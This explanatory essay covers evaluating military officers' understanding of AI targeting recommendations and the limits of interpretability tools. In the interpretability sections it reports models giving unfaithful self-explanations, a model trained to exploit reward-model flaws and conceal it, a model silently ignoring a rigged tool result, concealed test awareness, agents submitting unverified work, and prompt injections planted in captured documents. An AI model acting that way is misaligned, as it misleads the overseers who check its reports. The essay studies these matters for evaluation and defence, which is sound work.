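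People are also unreliable when they explain their own choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned its position. An intelligence officer who says that the antenna masts convinced her may be just as mistaken, and she may also soften her view if a general seems displeased.

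The agent is easier to examine than the officer in one respect. The software can have the agent assess the building afresh without the imagery report, as many times as needed, whereas the officer can't be made to forget the report. The software can also put a neutral question to one copy of the agent and a leading question to another.

The officer has other advantages. She may remember that she never checked the cellar, or that the source of the signals summary has been wrong before, even if neither fact is in a database. If she doesn't know the answer, she can call the drone crew and return in an hour with new information. If she says "I didn't look," that is useful because she would normally know. When the agent generates the same words, the commander should check the search log.

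## How could one measure whether operators understand a recommendation?

An army that relies on commanders to catch wrong targets needs better evidence that they understand a recommendation than how sure they feel after questioning the agent. It can get some by testing whether they can say what the recommendation is based on, what would change it and when it would be wrong. Several common measures don't test this.

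### Ratings, trust scales and acceptance rates

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as how well users feel they understand the system. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire. The eight-item version used in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) includes the statement "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." Commanders who overestimate their understanding of the system, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth, would also agree with that statement.

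Hoffman and colleagues also provide a checklist for judging whether an explanation is good. They say people who did not build the system should fill it in, which keeps developers from judging their own explanations, but the checklist assesses the explanation, not what a reader has learned from it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, therefore treats users' knowledge of the system, their trust in it and their joint performance with it as separate things to measure.

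Trust scales measure an attitude, which people can hold for good or bad reasons. Acceptance rates measure behaviour but not judgment, because a unit that rejects only wrong recommendations can have the same rate as one that rejects recommendations at random.

### What a study of air operations measured

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a language-model assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that works offline and answers questions using military manuals. One manual covers how to identify radars and command posts in reconnaissance images, so the work resembles the command-post example.

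Four image analysts took a ten-question test on the manual's basics, with only the manual to help them. Three got every answer right and one got eight, in an average of 26.5 minutes. The assistant also got eight, in 7.1 minutes, when it gave only the letter of each answer. Its score matched only the lowest analyst's, although the paper's abstract describes it as matching the human score. When the assistant had to add the short justification that an analyst would need to check each answer, the test took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst's 15. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

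No analyst used the assistant. The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at an average of 6 out of 7. The rating is some evidence that the job is hard, but not that the assistant makes it easier or that analysts would understand its answers.

Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and have designed a follow-up in which the same analysts will write a report with the assistant. They plan to measure workload, usability, trust and willingness to adopt the tool. An analyst who stopped checking the manual could report less work and more trust. The researchers would learn much more if some of the assistant's answers were wrong and they counted how many of those the analysts caught.

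### Predicting what the system will do

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing whether people can predict a system's output. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts what the system will do. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and the system's output, then predicts what the output would be if the case were changed. For example, a tester might ask the commander whether the agent would still have designated the building if the vehicles had parked there for only one night.

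Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The systems, which were not language models, classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Students predicted the system's output before and after seeing explanations. The system was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer themselves.

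The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and found a clear improvement in only two of 20 comparisons. Showing how much each personal detail mattered raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and showing a similar case raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points. Even if none of the explanations worked, chance would produce about one such result. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't reliably predict which ones would help them.

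In one example, the system had classified a review as positive, and the explanation named "bittersweet" as the word that made this likely. Students had to predict the result for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made a few other changes. The explanation did not help because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet". The commander's screen has the same gap, because it mentions three nights of parked vehicles but not whether one night would have been enough.

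Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to language models' own explanations. GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it didn't. The researchers calculated

precision = (altered questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer) / (altered questions where the explanation implies an answer)

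GPT-4's explanations scored 81–84% for precision on yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. A commander therefore can't tell from how sensible an explanation sounds whether it will help predict what the agent does next.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict GPT-4 without explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison in a study of 28 people. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when people saw GPT-4's explanations, a difference that chance could easily produce with 700 predictions in each condition. People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in their accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers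 had altered the questions, although the abstract reports consistent improvements.

Language models gain more than people do from reading explanations. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict three smaller models' answers to questions about a passage. After-the-fact rationales improved its accuracy by about 3–4 percentage points, and reasoning traces improved it by 18–24. Traces from Meta's Llama raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, but still by about 18 when it predicted the other models' answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

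*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable. It found that explanations from every model evaluated helped a predictor model and revealed information an outside observer would lack. This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a hurried officer can extract it. A language model can't replace officers in the test, because in Hong and Roth's study with people, the model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time.

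Prediction tests come closest to measuring whether people know what would change a recommendation. They can still mislead, because an officer may predict the agent perfectly but judge buildings poorly, or the reverse.

### Freezing an exercise to ask questions

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed a test of situation awareness for people such as pilots. Testers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They compare the answers with the simulator's record.

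In a targeting exercise, researchers might ask an officer how old the newest image of the building is, whether the two sources are independent, and what the agent would do if a new intercept placed the headquarters across the river. Asking during the exercise shows what the officer has in mind when deciding, whereas an interview afterwards gives the officer time to work out a better account.

The test depends heavily on memory. An officer who can find an image's date in two seconds has little reason to memorise it and would fail a question about it, but that question matters less than it seems to. After the first freeze, officers may also start memorising dates they would normally ignore.

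### Planted errors and teach-back

Airport security software sometimes inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Testers can directly measure whether officers catch mistakes in a similar way, by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones an officer rejects.

An officer can also catch errors by rejecting almost every recommendation, so testers have to count rejected correct recommendations too. They should also ask officers why they rejected a recommendation, because an officer might reject one over odd wording and never notice that the image is old. Planted errors are usually more common in tests than real errors are in service. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30%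 when only 1% did. Officers may therefore miss a larger share of errors in service than in a test where a quarter of the recommendations are wrong.

In teach-back, patients show a doctor that they have understood something by explaining it in their own words. The US Army's confirmation brief is similar: subordinate leaders state their understanding of an order they have just received. An officer could explain the command-post designation to a colleague without looking at the screen. Testers would score the explanation against a prepared list of the evidence, assumptions, alternatives and possible errors.

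Asking officers to explain a recommendation aloud can expose gaps they didn't know they had. But a confident speaker may score well by reciting the rationale, so testers should follow up with questions that the rationale doesn't answer, such as what else could explain the masts. Scorers may also disagree, and recent research funded by the US Navy suggests this could be a serious problem.

### Project Comprehension

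Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, presented Project Comprehension at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The researchers, all at Howard University, had language models respond to decision problems, some of them from naval settings, such as whether to engage or withdraw from an adversary's ship. Between three and five people rated each of 240 responses from 1 to 5 on six scales:

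- how clearly it communicated uncertainty
- how plausible it seemed
- how well it supported understanding
- how clearly it indicated its sources and assumptions
- how well it supported action
- how far it warranted follow-up questions

The researchers measured surface quality by averaging the scores for plausibility, support for understanding and support for action. Of the 240 responses, 35 (14.6%) had high surface quality but were unclear about their sources and assumptions. Such responses could easily mislead a commander, and the method could help an army find them.

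The raters agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. It was 0.10 for ratings of how well a response supported understanding. Researchers often treat values below 0.67 as too low for even tentative conclusions. Nias and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the responses. They may be right, but vague scales and a small group of raters could also produce it.

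Despite its name, the project hasn't yet tested anyone's comprehension. Raters judged how a decision-maker would probably interpret a response, but no decision-maker answered questions about one. The scale for sources and assumptions measures only how clearly a response presents them, so a response that clearly cited a report about the wrong building could get full marks. An army could still use the ratings to choose responses for testing officers' comprehension, starting with those that look good but have a weak basis.

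### A test with 40 recommendations

Suppose an army wants to know whether its agent's rationales help officers catch the agent's mistakes. Testers prepare 40 cases in which the agent designates a building as a command post, and ten of the designations are wrong. The testers know what each building is because the cases come from an invented town or from past operations with a known outcome.

Testers plant an error by changing the agent's input, for instance by substituting an image taken before the headquarters moved. The agent then writes its own rationale, because one written by a tester might be easier to recognize as wrong. Testers also prepare a correct and a wrong version of every case and vary which ten are wrong, so that a few unusually easy cases don't determine the result.

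All officers receive the same briefing on the town and the agent's known weaknesses, and have three minutes for each case. Testers assign them at random to one of three groups:

| Group | What officers see |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | The designation and the building's location |
| Rationale added | The same, with the agent's three-sentence rationale |
| Evidence only | The designation, the location and the source reports and images, but no rationale |

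The choice of errors can decide which group does best. If every error is visible only in the source documents, the evidence group will almost certainly come out ahead. The mix of errors should therefore resemble the mistakes the agent made in earlier trials, including some where the stated reasons don't support the conclusion. If enough officers are available, a fourth group could receive both the rationale and the evidence, which would be closest to what a commander should have.

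After some of the cases, officers also predict whether changing a detail, such as having one night of parked vehicles instead of three, would alter the agent's designation. Testers establish the answer by running the agent ten times on the altered case, and drop the question unless at least nine runs agree. Half of the changes should alter the designation, so that an officer who always answers "no change" scores only 50%. Officers then name what would be most likely to make the designation wrong, and two people who don't know which group each officer is in mark the answers.

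The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the improvement that the army wants to detect. Suppose officers with the rationale catch 50% of the errors and officers with the evidence catch 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

judgments of wrong recommendations. Each officer judges ten, so nine officers in each group might seem to be enough. But ten judgments by one officer are not independent, because a careful officer will tend to catch many errors and a careless one few. The number has to be multiplied by

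1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each officer judges and ρ is the correlation between one officer's judgments. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 171 judgments, or 18 officers, and the whole test needs 54. If ρ is 0.3, each group needs 34 officers. Comparing all three groups with one another calls for a stricter significance level, which raises the starting figure from 90 to about 120.

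Testers also have to count how many of the 30 correct recommendations officers reject. Suppose officers with the rationale reject five of the ten wrong recommendations and three of the 30 correct ones, while officers with the evidence reject seven wrong ones and nine correct ones. The evidence group catches more errors only because it rejects recommendations more readily. It is worse at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, with a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.0, compared with 1.3 for the rationale group.

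### From the test to operations

Officers who pass may still miss the same errors in combat, where nobody has told them to expect mistakes and they may be tired, frightened or under pressure from a superior.

Testers can reproduce some of these conditions by running the test at the end of a night shift, with the time limit officers would have in service. The time limit can change which explanation works best. In simulations for *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), explanations that included only a few factors were best for predicting a system's output under time pressure, but more faithful explanations were just as good when there was no time pressure.

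Planting errors in exercises would be less realistic than planting them in live operations, but much safer. An airport screener can learn within seconds that a weapon was fictitious, but a false target planted in a live operation could reach another headquarters before anyone withdrew it. The false report about the Chinese ship circulated widely before officials caught it.

A contractor may also replace or update the model after the test. Testers can run the new version on the original and altered cases without taking up officers' time. If its answers to the altered cases mostly match the old version's, what officers learned about the agent probably still applies. If many have changed, officers need new training and a new test. This check doesn't measure whether the new model's rationales are more persuasive, so the army would still need to test some officers again.

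The shortage of time with qualified people is the hardest limit to avoid. At three minutes a case, 54 officers would spend a total of 108 hours on the recommendations, not counting the briefing or the questions. Dantas and colleagues had only four analysts, and describe the pool of qualified people as extremely limited. Four people judging ten errors each would produce 40 judgments, fewer than half the number a single group needs, even if all were independent.

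A small unit could have each person use all three displays on different cases, in varying order. This needs fewer people because it compares each person's own results across the displays, but someone who has just examined source documents may then read rationales more sceptically. Several units could also pool their results. A unit that can do neither can still train on ten cases and discuss every missed error, as long as nobody treats the scores as proof that its officers understand the system.

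## Could interpretability tools replace the model's own account?

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal computations instead of asking the model about them. If such a tool could reliably show why an agent labeled a building a command post, the commander would no longer depend on the model's own explanation, which may leave out factors that affected the decision. An army can measure how well officers catch the agent's mistakes without knowing what happened inside the model.

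### How the tools work

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. The activation holds information the model has computed so far, but in a form people can't read.

A probe is a small program that estimates one property from an activation. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Researchers set w and b by training the probe on labelled examples. An army could train one on reports that staff had labelled as describing military or civilian vehicles. A probe covers only the property its builders chose, and it can detect information that the model never used in its answer.

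A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It rewrites the activation as a sum,

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where each d_i is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes almost all the f_i to zero for any one token, which leaves a short list of active features. A person or another language model then examines texts that activate a feature and gives it a label such as "antennas". The label is a guess and can be wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had software agents propose competing labels and test them on chosen prompts, which produced better labels than a single attempt.

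Attribution graphs trace how a model's internal features lead to an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million features, and calculated how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the next token. They then removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this path by replacing the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, and the output became "Sacramento".

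Other methods turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description without being asked a question. One model turns the activation h into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Developers train both to reduce the difference between h and the rebuilt version ĥ, and measure success as

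fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many texts. A score of 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reached 0.6–0.8 with three Claude models.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the best-known example of what a tool can reveal beyond a model's own account, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95.

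When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features, with no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped the computations that produce the answers.

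The schoolbook explanation is unfaithful, but anyone can use it to confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95. A commander can't check a designation so easily, and therefore has more reason to ask what produced it.

### Influences that a model leaves out

In the same study, a graph showed a model working backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone who read only the model's written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation.

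Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scored its answers, and not to disclose this. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared outside a conversation. The model often added a rhyme about the task after a poem. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of such features, the probability of the rhyme in one example fell from about 48% to 12%. This is better evidence than a label alone, because changing the internal activity changed the behaviour.

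Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example that is closer to an agent's work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before the tool returned its result, and an attribution graph supported this. The answer was right, but a reader would have assumed that it came from the tool. An AI agent doing intelligence work could likewise run a search, ignore what it found and still seem to report the result.

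A newer tool detects concepts that a model may never put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ affects the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. They then calculated

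lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model normally uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection (text planted to give the model instructions).

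Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. The lens may therefore show an important part of the model's reasoning. However, the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it might show "telephone" but not "telephone exchange", although the researchers describe extensions for phrases. Its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are also mostly unreadable.

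### How much the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that it took a person a few hours to understand one graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt took three hours and a quarter succeeded, each satisfying account would take 12 hours of expert work on average. The command-post agent handled much more text than those prompts contained, processing forty passages and writing several pages before making one designation.

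The graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which they take as given. Attention is the mechanism language models use to move information from one part of the text to another. This omission matters for intelligence work because a graph might show that information from the imagery report contributed to the designation, but not why the model drew on that report instead of the prisoner's statement.

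Descriptions in ordinary language are quicker to read, but they often contain inventions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model read only the NLA's description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. A judge model with access to the original text then checked each claim in the description:

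| Model examined | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions contained a lot of real information, but most of their claims had no support in the text. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA produced three other names. Some unsupported claims may correctly describe what the model had inferred or expected to come next, so the last column doesn't directly measure errors about the model's internal state. It does show that an operator couldn't take the details literally.

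NLA training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims. Lek and colleagues propose a different training method that limited the increase but did not eliminate the problem.

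Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text. That advice is workable for a researcher, who would treat an unsupported detail as noise, but riskier for a commander. A description of the agent's activity might mention a battalion call sign that appears in none of the forty passages, and an officer might mistake it for intelligence.

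Activation oracles have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% in either direction. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles given further training. The oracles also give no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tests five ways to add one, using oracles that had to recover a secret word researchers had trained into a model. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. An officer could list "command post", "relay station" and "telephone exchange", but the scores wouldn't reveal a possibility that nobody had thought of.

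### Do the tools help anyone predict the model?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help predict what would change a model's behaviour. They first had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary responses and find the cause by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. When the agent renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

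The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the model does this". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also send up to five requests to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an NLA.

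None of the three tools improved predictions about either of the two models studied, including when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the link between them. NLA descriptions included an explicit statement of this causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

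This is strong evidence against giving such output to operators as an explanation, but the experiment had limits. The predictors were AI agents, not people, and the experiment excluded attribution graphs and methods that alter the model's internal activity. It also covered only behaviour that researchers could explain directly by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

The tools have done better at finding behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had auditing agents look for the cause of a model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The agents found the cause more often with an NLA, and could do so without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. A wrong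 designation caused by an old image would probably leave no such sign, because military concepts are expected in that conversation.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

Examining activations would be less necessary if models could describe them accurately. Researchers test this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asking whether it detects an injected thought. They measure false alarms by asking the same question when they have injected nothing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting some injections with no false alarms.

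The ability is patchy, however, and depends heavily on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that the model detected 258 of them less than 32% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection. After the model received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. An army that asked an agent about the agent's internal state could therefore get a different answer just by changing the instructions.

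Noticing an artificial disturbance is also much easier than explaining a decision. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of the causes of their own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's. Each model predicted the other's responses about as well as the other model predicted its own. Earlier studies that used planted cues disagree about whether models have such knowledge, so the question remains open. For now, an operator has no good reason to assume that a model has special knowledge of its own reasoning.

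### Long agent runs

Researchers developed most of these tools on short, isolated prompts. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) points out that the final result of a long task often doesn't show where the agent started to go wrong. It describes probes trained on the activations at each step to distinguish steps that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Such probes might direct an engineer to the search after which the command-post agent stopped considering other uses for the building.

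Another study gives a sense of how far ahead such probes can see. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the moves of an agent navigating a grid. With four possible moves at each step, guessing gets a sequence of N moves right with probability 0.25^N:

| Moves predicted | Guessing | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 66.5% |
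| 5 | 0.1% | 7.3% |

The probe clearly detected information about later moves, but it got the five-move sequence wrong more than nine times out of ten. The agent's environment was also far simpler than an intelligence database.

Long texts also force researchers to choose where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 random tokens in each response for signs that the model suspected a test. In one evaluation, the NLA found fewer signs than the model's own text, partly because the random tokens often missed the short passage in which the model had voiced its suspicion. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it completely with a probability of

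0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Staff can choose obvious places to look, such as the words "command post", but the mistake may have happened several searches earlier.

Methods that trace an outcome to earlier steps in an agent's long run can't yet be compared consistently, so *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a common format for agents' instructions, tool calls and results. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) takes a simpler approach and labels what an agent does at each step without looking inside the model. In one case study, this method identified a pattern of submitting work without verifying it. An officer could understand that warning immediately, and an army could apply the method without access to the model's parameters.

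### What a commander could do with a list of features

Suppose the screen listed the features most active when the agent wrote "command post", and they were "antennas", "military radio" and "agreeing with the user". The last would be a useful warning if its label were accurate. The other two would add little to what the commander could understand about the system's general limits, the evidence, the assumptions and alternatives, and what would make the recommendation wrong.

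An operator who sees "antennas" on the list can tell that the concept was active, but not whether it came from the imagery report, how old the images are, or who owns the masts. If "telephone exchange" is missing, the agent may not have considered one, or the tool may have no feature for it. The operator also can't learn from the list, or from a debate between models, about a recent event that none of the forty passages mentioned.

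Feature lists could help more in learning the system's general limits, because testers can collect hundreds of them. They might find that the feature "agreeing with the user" is active in most designations that follow a leading question. They could then warn officers in training, without showing anyone a feature during an operation. The planted-cue test could reveal the same weakness with less work, so testers would probably run it first.

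### Who has access

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, and building the tools usually requires its parameters. In 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of popular models whose parameters are public. An army that runs such a model on its own computers can examine it directly. If it buys access to a closed model instead, the developer has to run the tools, and the developer's staff may not be cleared to see the intelligence in the prompt.

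A contract like the audit contracts Lindelauf and Meerveld propose could settle access to the model's internals in advance. Access would have to continue after updates, because a probe or set of features trained for one version of a model may not work on the next.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that developers don't fully understand how advanced models work, and that this makes the models harder to use in defence. It recommended a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability. The plan doesn't require suppliers to give commanders interpretability tools, and it isn't evidence that any fielded system uses them.

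### More modest roles

The tools are already useful before a model's release. During Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues object that Opus could guess the causes in the NLA study's four published examples from a description of the behaviour alone. Even so, a tool that leads engineers to the right guess sooner can save them time, provided they check the guess, as the researchers did here.

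Armies have reason to ask whether a model can tell an exercise from an operation, since it might behave differently in each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs that Opus 4.6 was treating the prompt as a possible test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's responses never mentioned that possibility. The 5% threshold is only slightly above the 4% of ordinary coding sessions that the method also flagged. But the signs generally became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which suggests that the method detects something real. Finding no warning signs would not prove that a model is safe, since interpretability methods can miss things, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own would very likely miss important computations.

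A probe could act as an alarm during an operation. It needs only a short calculation for each activation, so it could run on every recommendation. Suppose that five of a day's 100 recommendations rest on captured documents in which the enemy has planted instructions for the agent. If a probe flags four of those five and 5% of the other 95, staff will get about nine alarms, of which four are justified. Checking nine recommendations at seven minutes each takes about an hour, which is a reasonable amount of time. But officers might wrongly treat the other 91 as cleared, although one of them is also compromised. The real rates would have to come from tests that include the enemy's latest methods.

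Investigators of a mistaken strike have more time than operators, so they can more easily use methods that take experts hours. They would normally start by examining the documents and rerunning the agent with some of them removed. Interpretability tools could then help with questions that reruns can't settle, such as whether the model represented an image as out of date but still recommended the target. Investigators can recompute the model's activations only if the army began keeping the necessary records before the strike. These are the exact version of the model and everything it received and generated, including the passages its searches returned.
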